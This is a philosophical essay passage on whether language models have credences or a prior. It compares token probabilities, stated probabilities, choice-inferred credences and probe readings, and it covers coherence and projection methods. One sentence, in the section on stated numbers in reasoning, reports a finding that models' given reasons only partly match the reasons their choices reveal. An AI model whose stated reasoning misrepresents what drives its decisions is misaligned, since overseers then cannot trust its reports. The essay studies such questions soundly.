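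On the behaviourist view, an agent with orderly preferences has credences, whatever is happening inside it. The two views therefore disagree about a model that contains only a huge table of weather reports with an action beside each. If the model's actions match those of an agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain, the behaviourist says the model has that credence, and the mentalist says it doesn't, because nothing inside the model corresponds to it. But both views tie credence to action, so an internal signal that had no effect on what the model did wouldn't be a credence on either view.

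Smolin and Wilder use a view between these, quoted from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Belief is then partly a matter of degree, so a model could go from hardly having beliefs to clearly having them as its behaviour became more predictable.

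### The predictor and the character

The next-token distribution has a strong formal claim to be the model's prior, and of all the candidates it looks most like a textbook prior. Its probabilities over strings are exactly coherent, and reading a prompt conditions it exactly on a string. It covers every possible prompt, and training fixes it before the first conversation. Every word the model writes also comes from it.

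Token probabilities are weak as a prior in one respect, because they are about text rather than the world. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires a probability of rain, and the bridge principles for deriving one from token probabilities all have faults. Even perfect predictions of text wouldn't determine a single set of credences about the world that produced it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, raise a further problem about whose credences the text expresses. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then plays the assistant by continuing the script. They distinguish this character from the simulator, meaning the network and the procedure for drawing tokens. The simulator can play countless characters, but in their view it has no beliefs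 or goals of its own. A character can appear to have beliefs if the simulator plays it convincingly.

Token probabilities and stated probabilities can be far apart. Suppose the narrator of a detective story has revealed that the butler poisoned the tea, and the inspector, who doesn't know this, is about to say how likely it is that the butler did it. A good predictor gives a high probability to a low number such as "10%". The 10% is the inspector's credence, and the predictor needs to keep track of both that credence and the butler's guilt to continue the story well.

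The average of several characters' credences may not match the credence of any one of them. Suppose that after some prompt the network assigns a 0.7 probability to speaking as a careful forecaster, who would put the chance of rain at 30%, and a 0.3 probability to speaking as an alarmist, who would say 90%. The expected stated probability is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90% = 48%. Neither character has that credence, and the network doesn't need it, because its task is to predict which character will speak.

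Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot doesn't settle on a single character in advance, and they compare this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object before the first question, but a chatbot chooses nothing and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot sometimes reveals a different object that fits the answers just as well. A model's credence in rain could likewise be unsettled until it writes a number.

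They also mention that the model can easily avoid this by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Written reasoning can settle a credence in the same way, because once a model has written "about 30%", the rest of its reply is conditional on that number.

The claim that the simulator has no beliefs is open to challenge. In an earlier paper, Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. Similarly, a network could track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. In the detective story, a network that had lost track of who poisoned the tea would predict the later chapters badly.

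This reply shows that the predictor might have beliefs, but not that its next-token probabilities are those beliefs. In the story, the belief that the butler did it would be somewhere in the network while the output distribution favoured "10%".

Post-training may simplify the question. The blog post *janus simulators* describes a chatbot as a simulator that developers have trained to play only one character, a helpful and honest assistant. If that is right, the assistant's credences are the ones that matter to its users, and the natural places to look for them are what it says and does. But reinforcement learning rewards the model for its outputs, not for predicting text, so a post-trained model may no longer be predicting a character. Its token probabilities would then be closer to a policy for choosing words.

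### Probabilities of acting

The difference between a credence and a policy is clearest when the next token is itself an action, because its probability then depends on the costs as well as the credence, as with "treat" in the medical example. Suppose an agent follows the softmax choice rule and has a credence of 0.3 in rain. If getting wet costs 10 and carrying an umbrella costs 1, it writes "take" with probability 0.88. If getting wet costs 20, that probability rises to 0.99, though the credence in rain is still 0.3. The 0.88 and the 0.99 are propensities to act, which result from the decision, so they can't also be the credences that go into it.

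The 0.88 may still be a credence, but about the agent's own action rather than the weather. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have credences about its own actions while it is deciding what to do.

### Credences about one's own acts

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory shouldn't contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. One of their arguments uses a bet. Suppose you are deciding whether to go for a run, staying at home is worth 2 more to you, and someone offers you a ticket that pays 10 if you run. You should be willing to pay up to 8 for the ticket and then run, however likely you previously thought you were to run. A price of 8 for a prize of 10 would normally indicate a credence of 0.8, but here it reflects only the prize and your reluctance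 to run.

They also argue that such credences would be useless, because the expected utility formula ranks the options without using the probability that the agent will take them. Levi adds that an agent who is already certain not to take an option no longer regards it as open, so there is nothing left to deliberate about.

Włodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that these arguments don't rule out self-prediction. The bet on the run shows that a betting price is a bad measure of this kind of credence, but the credence could still exist unless a credence is only a disposition to bet. Mentalists can therefore resist the argument more easily than behaviourists.

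James Joyce, also in 2002, defended the use of credences about one's own acts in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In a standard example, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in the city he picks. If he becomes 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should be about 80% confident that Death is there, and Damascus starts to look better. His credence about his own act is useful because it affects his credence about the world. Joyce accepts that these credences are unusual, because a decision can make the belief about it true.

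Alan Hájek took the same side in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). On this view, a person reading a menu can be 90% sure from long experience that she will order dessert while she is still deciding whether to.

A model's probability for an action token is an extreme case of a self-fulfilling credence. If the network puts 0.88 on "take" and the software samples at temperature 1, the model takes the umbrella in 88% of runs; at 0.5, it would take it in 50%. Because this calibration is automatic, it is no evidence that the network has judged anything correctly. Spohn and Levi could fairly say that such a probability is just the choice itself.

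One could ask the model separately how likely it is to take the umbrella. Its answer could be wrong, so it is a better candidate for a credence about the model's own act. But the open models that Song and colleagues tested had no special advantage in predicting their own preferences between sentences. Even if Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek are right that an agent can have credences about its own acts, the 0.88 wouldn't be the model's credence in rain.

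### The number in the reasoning

A stated probability, like a prior, is about a proposition, because the question names one. A user can ask for the chance of rain, of rain and wind, or of wind if it rains. The best argument for calling the stated number the prior comes from written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the chance of rain is 30%, that an umbrella is worth carrying above 10%, and that it will therefore take one. The 30% is a premise of the decision and has the same form as the credence in the expected utility formula.

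A researcher could test whether the premise matters by changing the 30% to 5% partway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model now leaves the umbrella behind, its decision depended on the written number. If it still takes the umbrella, something other than the stated reasoning at least partly determined the decision. The second result is plausible, since Freedman and Toni found that the reasons models give only partly match the reasons their choices reveal.

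Keeling and Street object that a model's report is randomly sampled, so even if the model has a credence, chance decides whether the report matches it. They accept that people are similar, in that someone with a credence of 0.95 is disposed to say something close to 95%. Averaging many reports answers much of the objection.

Averaging doesn't help if the model forms its credence only while answering. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with several chains of reasoning suggests that this is partly what happens. A fresh copy might give 25% after one chain of reasoning and 45% after another. The average, 35%, summarizes the two fairly, but the model may never act on it.

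Orthodox Bayesian theory also does not allow credences to change through reasoning alone, because an ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence. A model's credence, however, can change as it reasons about a question, even without new evidence. Its credence at the start has the better claim to be the prior, even if its final credence guides its action. The number it states after reasoning is therefore a better account of what it believes when it acts than of its prior.

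### The credence behind the choices

For a behaviourist, the credence inferred from choices needs no further defence, since fitting the choices is what makes it a credence. The best empirical argument for it is that it predicts choices of a kind that the researchers left out when they fitted it. Smolin and Wilder tested this with a single equation for all decisions that come with an instructed threshold $\tau$, where $z$ is the inferred belief:

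$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and the model's belief is 0.3, the model acts with probability 0.75 when the threshold is 0.2 and 0.42 when it is 1/3. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply whether the instructions describe a probability threshold, the penalties for errors or a bet.

They fitted the equation on two of these descriptions and predicted decisions under the remaining one. They also fitted it on two subjects, such as kidney disease and the game Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance in the decisions. The predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Carryover from medicine to a party game would be expected if a model combined a belief with a threshold, but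 not if it had a separate habit for each kind of prompt.

The strongest objection is that the inferred credence may not be independent of the stated probability. If the models wrote down a probability in their reasoning and acted on it, the method just recovers that number. The inferred credence also covers only the questions for which someone has set up decisions, whereas a prior has to cover every question. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

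In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that a model's behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because researchers can't pay a model for winning a bet. They proposed looking inside the network instead, where researchers have complete access. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this doubt about behaviour was too pessimistic for strong models, at least when the prompt states what is at stake.

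### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small model that takes a network's activations as input and tries to read something from them. The simplest kind takes the activation vector $h$ for a sentence and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If this works, $w$ is a direction in the network's activations that may represent truth. This appeals to mentalists because the representation might be the model's belief, separate from its output.

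Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that such a representation should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model should have learned. It should be coherent, which for them includes covering "and", "or" and "not", and giving the same result for sentences that mean the same thing. It should be uniform, working the same way across all subjects, such as cities and numbers. Finally, the model should use it when producing text.

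High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned some property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

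Coherence isn't enough to identify truth either. Burns and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that give a statement and its negation opposite values, without using labels for which statements are true. But many other properties are consistent in the same way, such as being true in a novel or, more or less, being believed by most Westerners. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method was also fragile.

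There is weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They also found that probes worked better in later layers for more complex statements, which would make sense if the network evaluated the parts before the whole. A more elaborate probe might account for this.

Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along the direction they had found and checked how the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" changed, which tests whether the model uses that direction. This comes closer to a credence that guides action, though saying whether a statement is true is a very limited kind of action.

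Accuracy is the one standard on Herrmann and Levinstein's list that has no counterpart in decision theory. They include it because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well, and because interpreting anyone requires assuming that most of their simple beliefs are true. But it could mislead someone looking for a prior, because a probe trained for accuracy would extract information about the truth even if that information never affects the network's behaviour. Yamin and colleagues make the related point that researchers who tell the probe which sentences are true add information from outside the model, so the probe's output isn't straightforwardly the model's belief.

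Of these demands, Herrmann and Levinstein say least about updating. They leave open whether a model's beliefs should change by conditionalization during a conversation, partly because there were hardly any methods for tracking beliefs over time. A probe could therefore meet all four of their standards and still fail to reveal a prior.

#### Keeling and Street's verdict

Keeling and Street asked in 2024 whether credences, or degrees of confidence, are the best explanation of what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated space using commands such as "move left", and then describes the space, might have credences about the layout, or it might have picked up patterns in text that are enough for the task. A model's reports of confidence add little evidence, because it learned to talk as people do from human text.

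They consider probes better evidence, but still insufficient. If a model had desires about propositions, and the strength of those desires happened to match which propositions were true, a probe could predict truth by detecting desires rather than beliefs. Even a belief-like state might only mark a sentence as true or false, with no degree of confidence. They conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

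Later work answers part of this. The signal Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma comes in degrees, and changing it changes the model's stated confidence. But it concerns whether the model's own answer is right, not whether it will rain, and the experiments didn't test whether it affects a decision. Smolin and Wilder's results show degrees of belief in behaviour, which should satisfy a behaviourist. Keeling and Street were asking about mental states that cause the behaviour, so their question remains open.

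### Selling at one price and buying at another

If we accept both the token probability and the stated probability as a model's prior, someone could profit when they differ. Suppose a program trades on the model's behalf and treats both numbers as fair prices for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The normalised probability of "Yes" is 0.40 and the stated probability is 0.70. A trader can buy a ticket from the program at 0.40 when it uses the token probability and sell it back at 0.70 when it uses the stated one.

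| Program's gains and losses | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket at 0.40 | +0.40 − 1 | +0.40 |
| Buys a ticket at 0.70 | −0.70 + 1 | −0.70 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The program loses 0.30 whatever the weather, and the trader can repeat the deal for as long as the program keeps switching.

A model with two numbers could still have a coherent prior, because an agent that always bets by the same one avoids the sure loss. If the program uses only the stated probability, it buys and sells at 0.70, and the trader gains nothing by doing both. The 0.40 then plays no part in the betting, so it can't lose the agent money. The sure loss is a reason not to switch between the two numbers, but it doesn't show which one is right, or that neither is.

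The probabilities from a single route can still be incoherent. In an earlier example, the normalised token probabilities for rain and a dry day summed to 1.20, so an agent that always used them as betting prices would be open to a sure loss. The relevant test is whether the numbers from the chosen route cohere with one another.

In practice, the developer chooses the route, not the model, and might connect two programs to the same account, one that reads token probabilities and another that asks for a number. A margin on each trade would protect the account. If it sells only at 0.15 above its current price and buys only at 0.15 below, it sells at 0.55 instead of 0.40 and buys at 0.55 instead of 0.70, so the loss disappears. However, the margin also makes it turn down some good bets.

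### Having no single prior

Some would conclude that the model has no prior, because the numbers vary with the route, the wording, the character and the line of reasoning, and nothing about the network makes one of them the real one. This position has a respectable formal version, in which an agent's belief is a set of credences instead of a single one. An agent whose credences in rain run from 0.40 to 0.70 would buy a ticket only below 0.40 and sell one only above 0.70, so it could never lose money the way the program did.

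In the 1970s, Levi developed a decision rule for sets of credences. It permits any option that is best according to at least one credence in the set. Suppose the credences for rain range from 0.40 to 0.70, getting wet is a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1. The umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1, so the rule permits only taking it. If carrying it is a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.5, and the rule permits either choice. The difference between 0.40 and 0.70 matters only for decisions whose threshold lies between them.

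The best objection is that the set may contain numbers that don't belong in it. If post-training has turned the token probability into an exaggerated best guess, it isn't a second opinion about rain, and including it makes the agent look more undecided than it is. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for capable models, one inferred number predicted decisions about as well as two, which would be surprising if the models had no settled view. But they didn't include token probabilities among the outputs, and they found much less order in weak models.

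Several believers with different credences could also look like one confused believer. The main candidates in the literature, which Smolin and Wilder list, are the model as a whole, a single instance with its own conversation, and a character the model adopts. The inspector and the narrator of the detective story each have a clear view of the butler, but anyone who pooled their answers would get a wide range and might wrongly conclude that nobody in the story had a credence. Fixing the instance and the character first should remove some of the variation, and only what remains supports the claim that there is no single prior.

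### Repairing incoherent numbers

Someone who needs a coherent prior could also build one from the model's incoherent answers. The usual method is projection, which replaces the stated numbers $c_i$ with the coherent numbers $p_i$ that are closest to them:

$$\min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_i (c_i - p_i)^2$$

A model might give 60% to rain, 40% to wind, 30% to both and 80% to "rain or wind". The probability axioms require the first two numbers to have the same sum as the last two, but the first two add up to 100% and the last two to 110%. Projection spreads the error evenly by raising each of the first two by 2.5 percentage points and lowering each of the last two by the same amount.

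| Event | Stated | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| Rain and wind | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Rain or wind | 0.80 | 0.775 |

The projected numbers have a total Brier score 0.0025 lower than the stated ones, whatever the weather. Only the total is guaranteed to improve, however. If the day is dry, the projected credence in rain scores worse than the original.

The coherent credence nearest to a model's answers depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to rain and 0.30 to no rain. Minimizing squared distance gives 0.80 for rain, dividing both numbers by their sum gives 0.75, and averaging 0.90 with the 0.70 implied by the second answer on the log-odds scale gives 0.82. Each is the nearest on some reasonable measure, and the model's answers don't determine which measure to use.

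The result also depends on which other questions the researcher asks. A model that gives 0.75 to rain and 0.45 to a dry day has a projected credence of 0.65 in rain. If it also gives 0.30 to light rain and 0.10 to heavy rain, projecting all four numbers lowers the credence in rain to 0.60, even though its first two answers haven't changed.

It is harder to say whether the repaired prior belongs to the model, because any set of numbers, even a random one, has a nearest coherent set. If a random generator produces 0.90 for rain and 0.90 for no rain, projection turns them into 0.50 and 0.50, but the result isn't anyone's prior. But people's credences aren't perfectly coherent either, and decision theorists still find it useful to describe people by the coherent credences that fit them best.

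The size of the correction is a reasonable guide to whether the corrected numbers deserve to be called the model's prior. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by about 1.5 percentage points on average. A correction that small slightly adjusts a view the model already has. If the correction is 40 points, most of the view comes from the method. One could also check whether the corrected numbers predict the model's later choices better than the raw ones do. If they don't, the correction has produced only a prior that the model could have had.

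A developer could make the repaired numbers guide action by writing a program that collects the model's answers, projects them and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The prior would then belong to the model and program together, and the model alone might still act differently.

Even in such a system, projection makes credences coherent only at a single moment. The projected numbers in the table imply a credence of 0.275/0.625 = 0.44 in wind, given rain. If a user reports that it is raining and asks about wind again, the model might output 0.60. A program that kept 0.44 would update as a Bayesian agent should, but it would ignore the model's judgment of the new evidence. Projecting again from 0.60 would use that judgment, but the program's earlier credences would no longer constrain its later ones, so they would no longer work as a prior.
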